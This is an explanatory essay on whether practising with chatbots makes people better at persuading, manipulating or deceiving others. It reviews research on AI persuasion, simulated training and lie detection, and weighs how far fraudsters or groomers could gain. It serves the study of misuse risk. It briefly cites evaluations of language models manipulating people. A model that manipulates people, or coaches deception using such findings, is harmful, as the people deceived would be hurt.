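# Does practising on chatbots make people better at manipulating others?

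## What the question means

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play the part of another person in a conversation. Someone who dreads asking strangers for charity donations can tell a chatbot to act as a passer-by, make the request, answer an objection, try again, and ask afterwards what went wrong. A person who plans to keep the money can practise in the same way. The next day, either of them can ask a real stranger without the chatbot's help. Researchers can measure whether this training makes the stranger more likely to give.

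### Rehearsal, live assistance and automation

The fundraiser's evening is an example of rehearsal, which means practising a conversation with a simulated partner (a language model playing the other person) before having it, unaided, with a real one. If the fundraiser instead messages donors online while a chatbot suggests each reply, the chatbot is giving live assistance. If the charity replaces the fundraiser with a chatbot that writes to donors by itself, that is automation.

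Talk of AI "helping manipulators" often mixes up these uses, and research can too. *Social Skill Training with Large Language Models* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing an "AI Partner" for practice with an "AI Mentor" that gives feedback on how well the learner did and what to change. Its examples of mentors include a system that trains volunteer counsellors and another that gives people feedback while they write supportive messages, which is live assistance. A purer case of live assistance is the field experiment described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), in which customer-service staff at the e-commerce company Alibaba received text suggestions that they could adopt, change or ignore. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers both ends of the range. AI systems raised more for charity than professional canvassers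 did (automation), and elite debaters received coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them (rehearsal).

The distinction between automation and rehearsal matters because they require different things of the human. With automation, the operator needs little skill and can run many conversations. With rehearsal, the person has to learn the skill, but can then use it face to face or by phone, where there is no AI to detect or switch off. A company that runs a chatbot could in principle notice a fraud that its system is conducting, but in rehearsal it would see only the practice, which may look much like an honest fundraiser's.

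### Persuasion and its dishonest relatives

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or choices by communication, honest or not. A fundraiser who explains what ten pounds will buy is persuading, and so is one who falsely claims that a rich donor will double every gift. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses the word just as broadly. It separates rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses their capacity to reason. It treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a kind of manipulation. It does not count coercion as manipulation, because coercion takes options away.

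Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into those that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to each. For example, people call nagging manipulative even though it hides nothing, and a graphic warning about smoking works on the feelings, but few would object to it. A workable definition is influencing a person by deceiving them or by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. This is close to the philosopher Joel Rudinow's 1978 proposal, which defined manipulation as deceiving someone or playing on a supposed weakness.

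The difficulty of defining manipulation also makes it hard to measure. An experiment can count donations or record a change of opinion, but neither measure shows how the persuader achieved the result. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, since a participant's change of mind may result from manipulative cues, ordinary persuasion or both. If fundraisers who practised raise more, someone still has to read their conversations to learn whether they did so honestly.

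Manipulation includes social engineering and grooming. Social engineering is deceiving people into giving up money, information or access. Some of the definitions in *social engineering*, a glossary page from the US standards agency NIST, cover little more than tricking someone out of a password, while a broader one includes first winning the victim's confidence and trust. Grooming is building a child's trust in order to abuse them sexually. It can happen in person or online, as ECPAT's *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (2025) stress. *Understanding and Combating Grooming* (2024) uses the word more broadly, applying it to adults too, and to financial and terrorist ends. According to a 2013 British threat assessment cited by ECPAT, many online offenders now try to gain leverage over a child quickly instead of slowly building a relationship. In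 those cases, practice at winning trust would add less to the danger than the word "grooming" suggests.

Manipulation relies on trust, and so does honest work. Ziems and colleagues describe active listening as a skill for building trust and empathy, and they want more counsellors, nurses and managers to have it. But a person who notices hesitation and responds to it warmly can use that skill to keep a scam victim talking as well as to comfort a patient.

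In *Does Emotional Intelligence have a "Dark" Side?*, Davis and Nichols (2016) reviewed 34 studies and found that the harmful effects of emotional intelligence, the ability to read and manage feelings, often depended on a person's existing traits. One study of 252 adults found that people who knew more about regulating emotions generally treated others better. But among people with Machiavellian leanings, meaning a readiness to use others, those who knew more tended to behave worse. These correlations can't show that teaching the skill would change anyone's behaviour, but they suggest that people with bad intentions could also use what they learned in a course on rapport.

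### Better than what?

Uplift is how much better a person does with a tool than the same person would do with the next best means available. Organisations use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors. Under the paper's guidelines, researchers should state every effect "compared with" a named counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise).

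The chatbot's uplift depends on how the person could otherwise have prepared, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 20 in 100 strangers give to a fundraiser who has not prepared, 24 to one who has studied the charity's script, 27 to one who has practised with a friend, and 28 to one who has practised with a chatbot. The chatbot's advantage over no preparation is 8 in 100, but its uplift is 4 for a person who has only the script and 1 for a person with a friend willing to help.

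Besides scripts and friends, learners can turn to manuals, paid coaches, and trial and error on real people. Ziems and colleagues point out that expert training is expensive and scarce, that peers help only if they have experience, and that new teaching assistants often get a written guide and then first practise on actual students. A fraudster has the same alternatives, but they may be harder or easier to use. A friend or coach might refuse to help rehearse a swindle, or report it, which makes a private, tireless chatbot more valuable. But trial and error may be easier for someone who does not care about harming people and can learn from each refusal, at some risk of getting caught. A fraudster who works in a group may also have colleagues to practise with. So the uplift for a dishonest learner could be larger or smaller than for an honest one, and a trial with honest volunteers would not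 show which.

Studies of other AI risks face a similar difficulty. In research on chemical and biological weapons, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for that field, investigators often compare people who have AI tools with a control group that has ordinary internet access. It is hard to keep AI out of the control group, because search engines now include it and participants can use a chatbot outside study hours. This control would also be too weak for a study of conversation. People who only read scripts and manuals online would have had nobody to practise with, so part of any advantage for the chatbot group might come simply from having practised.

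### Performing with a tool and learning from it

People can perform better while using a tool without knowing any more once it is gone. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this. In one trial it cites, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised with or without a tutor built on GPT-4. Unrestricted access to the tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but when it was taken away, those students did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had it. A version of the tutor that gave hints and withheld solutions largely prevented this loss.

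Other trials suggest the opposite. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) contrasts a study of 211 people, whose unaided test scores rose after they had used an assistant, with trials of 1,222 participants in which unaided performance fell. The gain lasted among participants who had used the assistant to explain concepts but disappeared among those who had used it to write text. However, participants chose how to use it, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

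Scores earned with help are a poor guide to what people can do alone. In a logic-puzzle experiment, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that predictions based on people's AI-assisted performance overestimated how well they later did alone. The timing of the test also matters. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that some gains survived the removal of an assistant, but calls this "carry over" rather than "learning" because people were tested immediately after the task.

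In most of these experiments, the AI did part of the work, whether arithmetic, code or puzzles. In rehearsal the learner does the talking, so there is less reason to expect the loss that follows when a machine takes over the effort. (A fundraiser who reads out lines the chatbot wrote loses that advantage.) Riva and colleagues describe a rollout to 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The agents kept part of their gains when the system went down, which suggests that people can pick up conversational habits from an AI. But they had live help and were practising on real customers, so it is unclear whether simulated customers would work as well.

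### How to read the numbers

A randomised trial assigns people to groups at random, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance and researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment. The control group doesn't get the treatment, and the meaning of the result depends on what it gets instead. In the DeepMind study, the control group read cards that already leaned towards one side, so the study measured how much chatting with an AI adds to the effect of reading slanted material.

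The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows the other terms at work. Participants had a text conversation with an AI, with a professional canvasser or, in the control group, about a neutral topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They were the targets, a target being the person someone is trying to influence and, in experiments, a consenting participant. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points over the control group. A percentage point is one point on a scale from 0 to 100, here a penny per person on average. (In the invented example above, the step from 20 to 28 donors in 100 is 8 percentage points, although it is also a 40% increase.)

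The 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 1.5 to 11.6 points. Such an interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. When an interval includes zero, the study has neither established an effect nor ruled one out, and a wide interval may leave room for a large effect.

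Cohen's d makes results on different scales comparable. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Riva and colleagues cite a trial of 52 software developers in which those who learned a new programming library with AI averaged about 50% on a later quiz, and those who learned it without AI averaged about 67%. That 17-point gap corresponds to a d of 0.74, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 23 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average developer who learned without AI outscored about 77% of those who learned with it. The rise in unaided test scores among the 211 assistant users was smaller, at 0.27 standard deviations, and the fall across the 1,222 participants was about 0.42.

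### Four links in a chain

For rehearsal with a chatbot to make someone more dangerous, four things must all hold:

1. The simulation is realistic. A chatbot that plays a donor has to object, hesitate and agree in roughly the circumstances in which real donors do.
2. Practice improves skill. The learner gets better at asking, and does not merely find out what this chatbot responds to.
3. The skill transfers. It carries over to new people, situations and times, including a stranger who is in a hurry a month later.
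4. The gain exceeds the alternatives. Practice with a chatbot has to beat the script, the manual, the human partner and the attempts on real targets that the same person would otherwise have used.

Practice partners can be more or less realistic, and a crude one may be good enough for some purposes. Ziems and colleagues mention the programmer's habit of explaining a problem to a rubber duck, which helps people find their mistakes even though the duck contributes nothing. But a crude partner may also harm the learner. For example, a simulated donor who gives in too easily could teach a fundraiser to stop too early or push too hard.

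Most experiments test only part of the chain from realistic simulation to learning to transfer. A rising score against a chatbot is weak evidence even of skill, because the learner may have adapted to the software. Poor results with real strangers would show that something had failed, but not whether it was the simulation, the practice or the transfer. If people who practised did better with real strangers than a control group that had not, that would be much stronger evidence, because all three must have worked well enough. It would still not show whether practising with a chatbot is better than practising with a friend and a script.

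## What earlier research says about practice, feedback and transfer

Trainers had people rehearse difficult conversations long before chatbots could take part. Medical students break bad news to actors, new managers practise a reprimand on a colleague, and detectives question someone playing a witness. Nearly all the research on such training concerns honest work, but it bears on the same questions of whether practising with a realistic partner improves a skill and whether that improvement changes the result with a real person.

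### Software in place of a person

The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Virtual Simulations Versus Mannequins and Real Persons* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pools the results of 27 randomised trials into one estimate. The trials had 1,480 participants in total, all in medical and nursing education, and each compared virtual simulation with practice on a mannequin or a real person. In virtual simulation, trainees deal with characters, instruments and scenes on a screen or headset.

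Much of that training had nothing to do with conversation. Some trainees learned to insert a drip, and others to use an ultrasound probe. Only five trials measured communication skills, and all five compared virtual practice with practice with real people. On average, the virtual groups scored 0.02 standard deviations lower, which is practically no difference, but the 95% confidence interval runs from -0.62 to 0.58. The average trainee in the virtual group could therefore have outscored anywhere from about 27% to 72% of those who practised with people.

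Jiang and colleagues also ran a sequential analysis, which checks whether there are enough data to settle a question, and concluded that more trials would hardly change the result. However, they set it to detect a mean difference of 2.0. If that is in standard deviations, like their pooled results, the check rules out only effects far larger than a training course is likely to produce. Newer trials favoured the software more than older ones did, but five trials are weak evidence of a trend.

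The examiners also tested communication in simulated examinations, not with patients. And if two kinds of practice produce equal results, both may have worked or neither may have. However, Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that simulation teaches more than lectures do. They also cite *Virtual Patient Simulations in Health Professions Education* (Kononowicz, Woodham and colleagues, 2019), a review of 51 trials with 4,696 participants, which found that virtual patients taught skills better than traditional education did, and knowledge at least as well. It is much less clear whether real patients benefit, because few good studies have measured this.

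If practising with software works as well as practising with a person, it adds little for a medical student whose school already hires actors as practice partners, but more for a swindler who has nobody to practise with.

### From the training room to the job

Behaviour modelling training teaches workplace skills, including how to handle conversations. Trainers pick out specific behaviours, show people using them well, have trainees practise, give feedback and encouragement, and take steps to help trainees keep using the behaviours at work. The training has large effects on knowledge and skill but modest effects on what people do in their jobs, according to QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training*, a research summary for child-welfare agencies that draws on a 2005 meta-analysis by Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan.

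So people can learn to do something and then mostly not do it. According to QIC-WD, the training is more effective when, among other conditions, trainees set goals for using what they learned, someone rewards them for using it, and their supervisors take the training too. A person practising at home with a chatbot can set goals but has no supervisor. A sales office or an organised fraud operation could provide both the rewards and the trained supervisors. Unlike the typical trainee, a lone fraudster doesn't need a manager to remind him to use the technique, because he wants the money.

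### Why practice can fail

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that experts owe much of their ability to deliberate practice, meaning effortful exercises aimed at a particular weakness, with feedback on each attempt. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara and colleagues pooled the studies on this and found that practice accounted for a fair share of the differences in people's performance in games, music and sport, but almost none in the professions. Ericsson objected that they had counted activities too loose to qualify as deliberate practice. The two sides disagree about how far the right kind of practice can take someone, but neither holds that repetition alone is enough.

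Feedback does not always improve performance either. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance with a Cohen's d of 0.41, which means the average person who received it did better than about 66% of those who did not. But more than a third of the feedback interventions made performance worse. Neither chance variation between samples nor the difference between praise and criticism could explain this. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well as it shifts people's attention from the task to themselves. If so, telling a fundraiser that she never mentioned what the money was for should help her more than telling her that she is a natural.

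A third reason practice can fail is the environment in which it happens. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein the good instincts of firefighters and nurses, but in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed that experience produces real skill under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person needs an adequate opportunity to learn them, which in practice means finding out fairly soon, and accurately, how each attempt turned out. They cite a review that found genuine expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers and among court judges and personnel selectors, whose work involves judging other people.

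In some environments, people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had strong hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. A fundraiser who practised on a simulated donor that gave in too easily would likewise learn the wrong lessons, and would become more confident. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy.

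### Learning to question children

One line of research has followed people from simulated practice to real interviews with children who may have been abused. Researchers broadly agree that interviewers should ask open questions that let the child describe events in their own words, and avoid questions that offer a choice of answers or suggest one. But even after intensive courses, interviewers still ask closed and leading questions, and any gains tend to fade soon after the training ends.

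The conditions set out by Kahneman and Klein suggest why. In almost 70% of suspected cases, the child's statement is the only evidence, according to Pompedda, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Mega-Analysis of the Effects of Feedback*. Interviewers therefore seldom learn whether what they heard was true, and someone whose leading questions have produced a false account has no reason to change.

Francesco Pompedda, Pekka Santtila and their collaborators built a simulator for practising interviews about child sexual abuse, in which the truth of each case is known. They first used it with 21 psychology students, in Pompedda, Zappalà and Santtila's *Simulations of child sexual abuse interviews using avatars paired with feedback* (2015). Later versions have 16 computer-generated children (avatars), aged four or six. Half have a memory of abuse and half have an innocent explanation. A human operator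 classifies each question, and the software, which doesn't use a language model, then plays a video clip of the answer, with probabilities taken from research on how real children respond. For example, when an interviewer repeats a question about something that did not happen, a four-year-old avatar that first answered no will change to yes half the time.

Each interview lasts up to ten minutes. Afterwards, people in the feedback group get outcome feedback, which tells them what had really happened to the avatar, and process feedback, which explains why two of their questions were good and two were poor. The control group conducts the same number of interviews but gets no feedback.

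#### What happened in the simulator

The mega-analysis combined raw data from nine such studies, with 394 students, psychologists and police officers in total. With each successive interview, the share of recommended (mostly open) questions rose by 5.3 percentage points more with feedback than without it (confidence interval 4.7 to 6.0). The average effect was clear, but only 93 of the 223 people who received feedback (42%) improved by more than measurement error could plausibly explain.

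More practice seemed to help. Among people who did four interviews, 23% showed a reliable improvement, compared with 80% of those who did eight. But all 40 people in the eight-interview group came from one study of students, so something else about that study may explain part of the difference.

The type of feedback mattered too. Pompedda, Antfolk and colleagues (2017), in *A combination of outcome and process feedback*, divided 48 people into four groups, which received outcome feedback, process feedback, both or neither. The combination had the strongest effect on the questions people asked and on whether they reached the right conclusion, although 12 people per group is thin evidence. In the mega-analysis, process feedback alone raised the share of recommended questions by about 16 points, while outcome feedback alone had no clear effect on any measure. This matters for comparing rehearsal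 with its alternatives, because trial and error already provides outcome feedback. For example, a fundraiser who hears refusals all afternoon learns that something is wrong without learning what it is.

Watching examples may help even more than comments. In one of the nine studies, some psychologists saw good and bad interviews and their consequences. The mega-analysis estimates the benefit at 27 points, based on the 22 people who saw the examples.

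#### What happened with real children

The best test of transfer is *Transfer of Simulated Interview Training Effects into Interviews with Children* (Pompedda, Palu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers randomly assigned 40 psychologists in Italy and 69 psychology students in Estonia to six avatar interviews with or without feedback. A week later, each participant interviewed two young children who had taken part in a staged event at school, such as a pirate game. Nobody received feedback during these interviews. The researchers had filmed the event, so they could check what the children said.

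| | Psychologists, Italy: feedback / none | Students, Estonia: feedback / none |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended questions, avatars | 63% / 31% | 69% / 53% |
| Recommended questions, real children | 40% / 26% | 41% / 28% |
| Correct details, interviews where the child talked about the event | 47% / 21% | 57% / 70% |
| Correct details, all interviews | 14% / 14% | 49% / 65% |

The habit of asking better questions carried over at reduced strength. In Italy the gap between the groups shrank from 32 points with avatars to 15 with children, and in Estonia from 17 to 12. (The avatar figures average all six interviews, including the first, which came before any feedback. The gap at the end of training was probably wider, and the loss greater.)

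The differences with real children were substantial for a training session of an hour or so. Cohen's d, recalculated from the published tables, is about 0.8 for Italy and 0.7 for Estonia. The tables list it as 0.04 for both, which would be negligible, but that figure appears to come from mistakenly dividing the difference by the variance instead of the standard deviation.

It is less clear that the better questions achieved anything. In the Italian study, among children who talked about the event, those interviewed by the feedback group gave a much higher share of correct details. But children talked about it in only 12 of the feedback group's 40 interviews, against 23 of the control group's 36. If the training affected which children talked, these children are not comparable between the groups, and across all the interviews the groups were level. In Estonia nearly all the children talked,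 and the feedback group did worse. Its interviewers drew out more correct details but also more incorrect ones, a result that Pompedda and colleagues call perplexing. In both countries, feedback did not make the interviewers significantly better at working out what had happened.

Chinese students in *Effects of combining feedback and hypothesis-testing* showed the same split even within the simulator. Feedback improved their questions but had no significant effect on whether their conclusions were right. People seem to learn the specific behaviour they get feedback on, so studies need to measure separately whether they also get better at achieving its purpose.

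#### What happened in police work

In *Transfer of Avatar Training Effects to Investigative Field Interviews of Children*, Kask, Pompedda and colleagues (2022) tested the training on 22 Estonian police investigators. Half did four avatar interviews with feedback. The other half did four without feedback and then, in a later session, four with it. In the simulator, the first group improved, while the second stayed at about the same level until it also received feedback.

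The investigators also handed over transcripts of real interviews with children in abuse cases. Recommended questions rose from 48% of all their questions before training with feedback to 59% afterwards, and suggestive questions fell from about six per interview to about two. Children who had not already reported abuse were no less likely to do so when the interviewer asked fewer direct questions, although some interviewers had feared they would be.

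This is the only one of these studies to examine actual cases, but it has the weakest design. Kask and colleagues planned to compare the feedback and no-feedback groups in the field, but too few investigators signed up and several dropped out. They instead compared all the interviews from before the feedback training (about two dozen) with all those from after it (about one dozen), from 17 people in total. This comparison can't show whether feedback caused any improvement, because it had no group that went without feedback over the same period. The investigators also chose which transcripts to submit, and after a course on good questions they may have picked their better ones. The main result has a p-value of 0.022 on a one-sided test, which counts only improvements. An ordinary two-sided test would give roughly double that, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

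An improvement of 11 points is still plausible, given what the randomised studies found with staged events. It is uncertain how long it would last. Kask and colleagues cite a more extensive training programme in which the share of open questions rose from 30% to 58% and the gains lasted at least a year. The mega-analysis cites work in which performance deteriorated rapidly once feedback stopped. In the Estonian police study, investigators who had no real interview within a month did two more practice interviews with avatars to maintain the effect.

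### What to expect of someone practising influence alone

A fundraiser who practises on a chatbot but never asks for feedback is like the people in the control groups, who barely improved. If she asks, the chatbot can comment on particular things she said. A manual can't do that, and strangers in the street rarely explain why they refused. If the small study of feedback types is right, much of the improvement from rehearsal would come from these comments, more than from the conversation itself.

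However, the simulator's feedback was based on decades of research into which questions work, and it came from a system that had a record of the true story. A chatbot's feedback would lack both. A chatbot that reviews a request for money has no record of what a real donor would have done. Its advice might be sound, since people have written a great deal about persuasion, but it might also be fluently written and wrong, in which case the learner would pick up a bad habit as efficiently as a good one. A dishonest learner specifically needs accurate advice about what makes a particular kind of person suspicious.

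The partner does not need to be lifelike in every respect. In *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers* (2024), Baugerud, Johnson and colleagues found that professionals who questioned an AI-driven child avatar behaved much as they do in real interviews, although the study did not test whether anyone learned from it. Police trainees often complain that role-players are unconvincing, but *Police officers' perceptions of a training course designed to enhance open-ended questions* (2024) points to other requirements for transfer: the simulation has to provoke the mistakes learners tend to make and let them see good technique succeed. A simulated donor who is merely pleasant, or who refuses at random, would meet neither requirement.

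Even with good advice, the effect on real people would probably be smaller than the effect in rehearsal. Suppose, as an invented example, that one way of opening a conversation raises the number of strangers who give from 20 in 100 to 26 in 100. Suppose also that rehearsal makes the fundraiser use it in 15 more conversations out of every 100, about the size of the change among the Italian psychologists. She would then gain 15% of 6, or 0.9 extra donors per 100 people. To gain more, she would have to use the technique nearly every time or learn several that work.

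The training courses in this research lasted from an hour to a few weeks, and their effects often faded. A chatbot could help because a person can practise with it every evening, try the skills on people the next day, and bring back the conversations that failed. This would combine process feedback from the chatbot with outcomes from real people, and it would be at least as useful to a fraudster as to a fundraiser. None of the child-interview studies tested this combination.

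Influence is probably a less regular environment than interviewing children, who aren't usually trying to work out whether the interviewer is cheating them. The target of a fraud may be, and people differ in what makes them suspicious. But the number of attempts also matters. Kahneman and Klein count poker among the learnable games because a player who can recognise favourable bets comes out ahead over many hands, despite losing plenty of them. Someone who approaches hundreds of strangers can similarly profit from a small advantage, and has far more chances to discover which parts of the rehearsal were wrong than someone who rehearses for a single conversation, such as asking for a pay rise, and may never find out whether the practice helped.

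## Whether practice makes people better at deceiving

The trainees described so far practised honest work. A fraudster also has to say false things and be believed. Psychologists have studied this skill directly, without AI, by timing people as they practised lies, comparing prepared lies with spontaneous ones, and asking thousands of judges to say who was lying.

### Lying faster

Lying usually takes longer than telling the truth, because the liar has to hold back the true answer and produce a false one. If practice makes lying easier, this delay should shrink.

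Hu, Chen and Fu (2012), in *A Repeated Lie Becomes a Truth?*, tested this with 48 people in Jinhua, China. Names, dates and towns appeared on a screen, and participants pressed one key if the detail was their own and another if it was not. In one round they answered honestly, and in the other they posed as someone else. All three groups later repeated the task. In between, a control group did something unrelated for 15 minutes. A second group saw their own response times and errors, learned that these could reveal their lies, and were told to lie faster. A third group got the same information and instruction, plus 360 trials of practice at lying.

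In the group that practised, the extra time people took to lie fell from 109 to 16 milliseconds. In the group that only got the instruction, it fell from 112 to 63, and in the control group it did not change significantly. So about half the gain came from telling people what to fix, which fits the earlier evidence that feedback matters more than repetition. Hu and colleagues conclude that training eliminated the delay, but because the group had only 16 people, a remaining delay of nearly 40 milliseconds would also fit the data. Everyone practised and took the test on the same few personal facts, so the experiment can't show whether they would also tell a new lie faster.

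Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Learning to Lie*. Their 42 students at Ghent University answered yes-or-no questions about their day, such as whether they had drunk water, and a colour signalled whether to lie. Everyone started by lying half the time. Over the next 540 trials, one group lied on 75% of the questions, a control group on 50% and a third group on 25%. These differences came from only half of the questions; on the other half, all three groups kept lying half the time. At the end, everyone went back to lying half the time on all the questions.

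During training, the frequent liars got faster even on the questions without extra practice, where their delay fell from 222 to 53 milliseconds. After training it rose back to 180, and the groups no longer differed significantly on those questions. They still differed on the questions used for the extra practice. The table gives the delay in milliseconds before and after training.

| Share of lies in training | Questions with extra practice: before / after | Other questions: before / after |
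|---|---|---|
| 75% | 111 / 24 | 222 / 180 |
| 50% (control) | 226 / 131 | 148 / 171 |
| 25% | 189 / 269 | 163 / 127 |

The frequent liars ended up with almost no delay on the lies they had practised, but they had also started with the shortest delay. Their delay fell by 87 milliseconds, while the control group's fell by 95. Much of the final difference between the groups arose because the people who mostly told the truth became slower at lying. These results are weak evidence that the extra lying helped, and with 14 people per group the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit for other lies.

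Other experiments have found that the delay persists despite practice, and *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* (2021) describes a "heated debate" on the subject. Hu and colleagues suggest that people in some earlier studies merely repeated the task without trying to improve.

Lying faster in a laboratory doesn't show that someone can exploit a victim. Participants answered by pressing keys, lied when the researchers told them to, and had nobody to convince. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs* (2016) uses a theory that divides lying into four parts: the truth coming to mind, deciding to lie, constructing the lie, and acting sincere. It points out that this kind of task leaves out the deciding and the acting. A yes-or-no answer also takes very little constructing. The offenders in the study were much slower when lying and made nearly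 twice as many errors, but without a comparison group, the study can't show whether experience of crime had made lying easier for them.

### Preparing a lie

Answering faster helps a liar only if the listener would have noticed a slower answer. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible signs relate to lying. On average, liars were tenser and less forthcoming than truth-tellers and told less compelling stories, but many signs had little or no connection with lying. *Paraverbal indicators of deception* (Sporer and Schwandt, 2006) examined nine features of speech. Higher pitch, slower answers, more speech errors and shorter messages were reliably linked to lying when all studies counted equally, but only two features were when larger studies counted for more. The effects were small, and many varied with the circumstances, including whether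 the speaker had prepared.

The laboratory training would reduce how much lying slows a person's answers. But Hu and colleagues' participants answered only about a tenth of a second faster, which a listener would probably not notice.

The best evidence on preparation comes from a 2006 paper by Bond and DePaulo. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* pooled research in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In 15 of the experiments, researchers varied whether speakers had time to prepare. Judges were slightly worse at telling lies from truths when the speaker had prepared (Cohen's d of 0.14), and prepared statements seemed slightly more honest (0.13). Both effects are very small, as Bond and DePaulo cite a survey of social psychology that treats 0.20 as small. Comparisons between different studies gave mixed results, with prepared statements seeming slightly less honest.

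Liars in these experiments had time to plan, which is much less preparation than rehearsing with a partner and getting feedback. Planning also helps mainly with questions the liar expects. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (2019) describes an experiment in which interviewers made unexpected requests, such as asking people to draw the layout of a place. The liars struggled, and 80% of liars and truth-tellers could be classified correctly from their answers. A practice partner that asks unexpected questions could in principle prepare someone more broadly than a script does. But if practising one lie does little to improve another, as the Ghent experiment suggests, the person would have to rehearse a great many answers.

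### How much room is there to improve?

Across the research that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people judging whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Police officers, psychiatrists and other supposed experts did no better than anyone else when they judged the same statements. Bond and DePaulo conclude that, for people judging in real time without special aids, "many lies are undetectable". This suggests a limit to how much practice can help, since liars who are rarely caught without it have little room to improve.

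The 54% is an average over true statements and lies, so it doesn't show how often people believe lies. Judges rejected about 48% of lies, but they also rejected 39% of true statements. If practice removed every sign of lying, people would believe lies 61% of the time instead of 52%, as often as they believe true statements. A liar could therefore gain at most about 9 percentage points in this way from one short encounter.

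The more a target already trusts a liar, the less practice can add, so the possible gains are probably smaller in ordinary life than in experiments. Judges in an experiment know that some statements are false and have to give a verdict on each one, whereas people in conversation accept much of what they hear without thinking about it. Even in the laboratory, people judged the person they were talking to as truthful about 65% of the time, compared with about 56% for those who watched someone else's conversation.

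Lies leave nonverbal signs that most listeners miss. In a meta-analysis cited by Matsumoto and Hwang (2020), combinations of these signs identified lies with nearly 68% accuracy. Practice might matter more against a trained interviewer or software that could use such combinations, but few fraud victims have help from either.

A more serious problem with the ceiling argument is that it assumes a liar can't be believed more often than the average honest person. People disbelieved 39% of true statements, so a liar who seemed more honest than most honest people could be believed more than 61% of the time.

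### Why some people are believed

According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine, some speakers tend to be believed by virtually everyone, while others arouse suspicion. These impressions hold across audiences and cultures, and for most people they are unrelated to whether the speaker is honest. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* (2019) cites work in which a speaker's demeanour explained up to 98% of the variation in how accurately people judged them.

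Levine also argues that judges beat chance because a few people are terrible liars. The arithmetic is plausible, since judges would be right 54% of the time if 8 speakers in 100 always gave themselves away and the judges guessed about the other 92. Practice would then mainly help those 8, if it helped anyone.

However, *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* found no support for the idea that some people are generally easier to read, although some statements were easier to judge than others. It analysed more than 45,000 judgements and included several statements from each speaker, which made it possible to separate the effect of the speaker from that of the statement. Speakers could still differ consistently in how believable they are. If a man always looks honest, people will judge him correctly when he tells the truth and wrongly when he lies, so they may be no more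 or less accurate with him overall than with anyone else, even though he is better placed to commit fraud.

It is less clear whether a person can learn to look honest. People can sometimes change stable traits, as actors do when they learn new accents. Levine and his colleagues identified 11 indicators of a sincere manner but found that they work as a whole, so practising them one at a time might achieve little.

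Practice could plausibly help in two other ways. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which pooled studies of the behaviour that people take for lying, found a strong correlation (0.59) between seeming incompetent and seeming deceptive to listeners. Someone who has rehearsed asking for money 50 times may sound more competent, whether or not the story is true. Bond and DePaulo also found that people with a strong reason to be believed looked less honest even when they were telling the truth, perhaps because they feared being disbelieved. Rehearsal might calm them. Neither benefit would show up in a test of whether judges can tell lies from truths, because honest speakers would gain as well.

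A ruthless personality does not seem to be enough to make someone a good liar. *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (2015) used a game in which people lied to each other, and found that Machiavellian, psychopathic and narcissistic traits did not predict success at the game. People who considered lying more acceptable were better at it. They may have had more practice or felt less guilty, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

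### Deceptions that last for weeks

Most of this research concerns one short encounter with a stranger. Romance fraud or grooming can go on for weeks, so the target has time to compare the liar's stories but may also come to trust the liar. Bond and DePaulo found signs of both effects. Judges who had already seen a speaker were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who had not, but they were also somewhat more inclined to believe that speaker. Even long-term acquaintances detected lies at rates within a few points of 50%.

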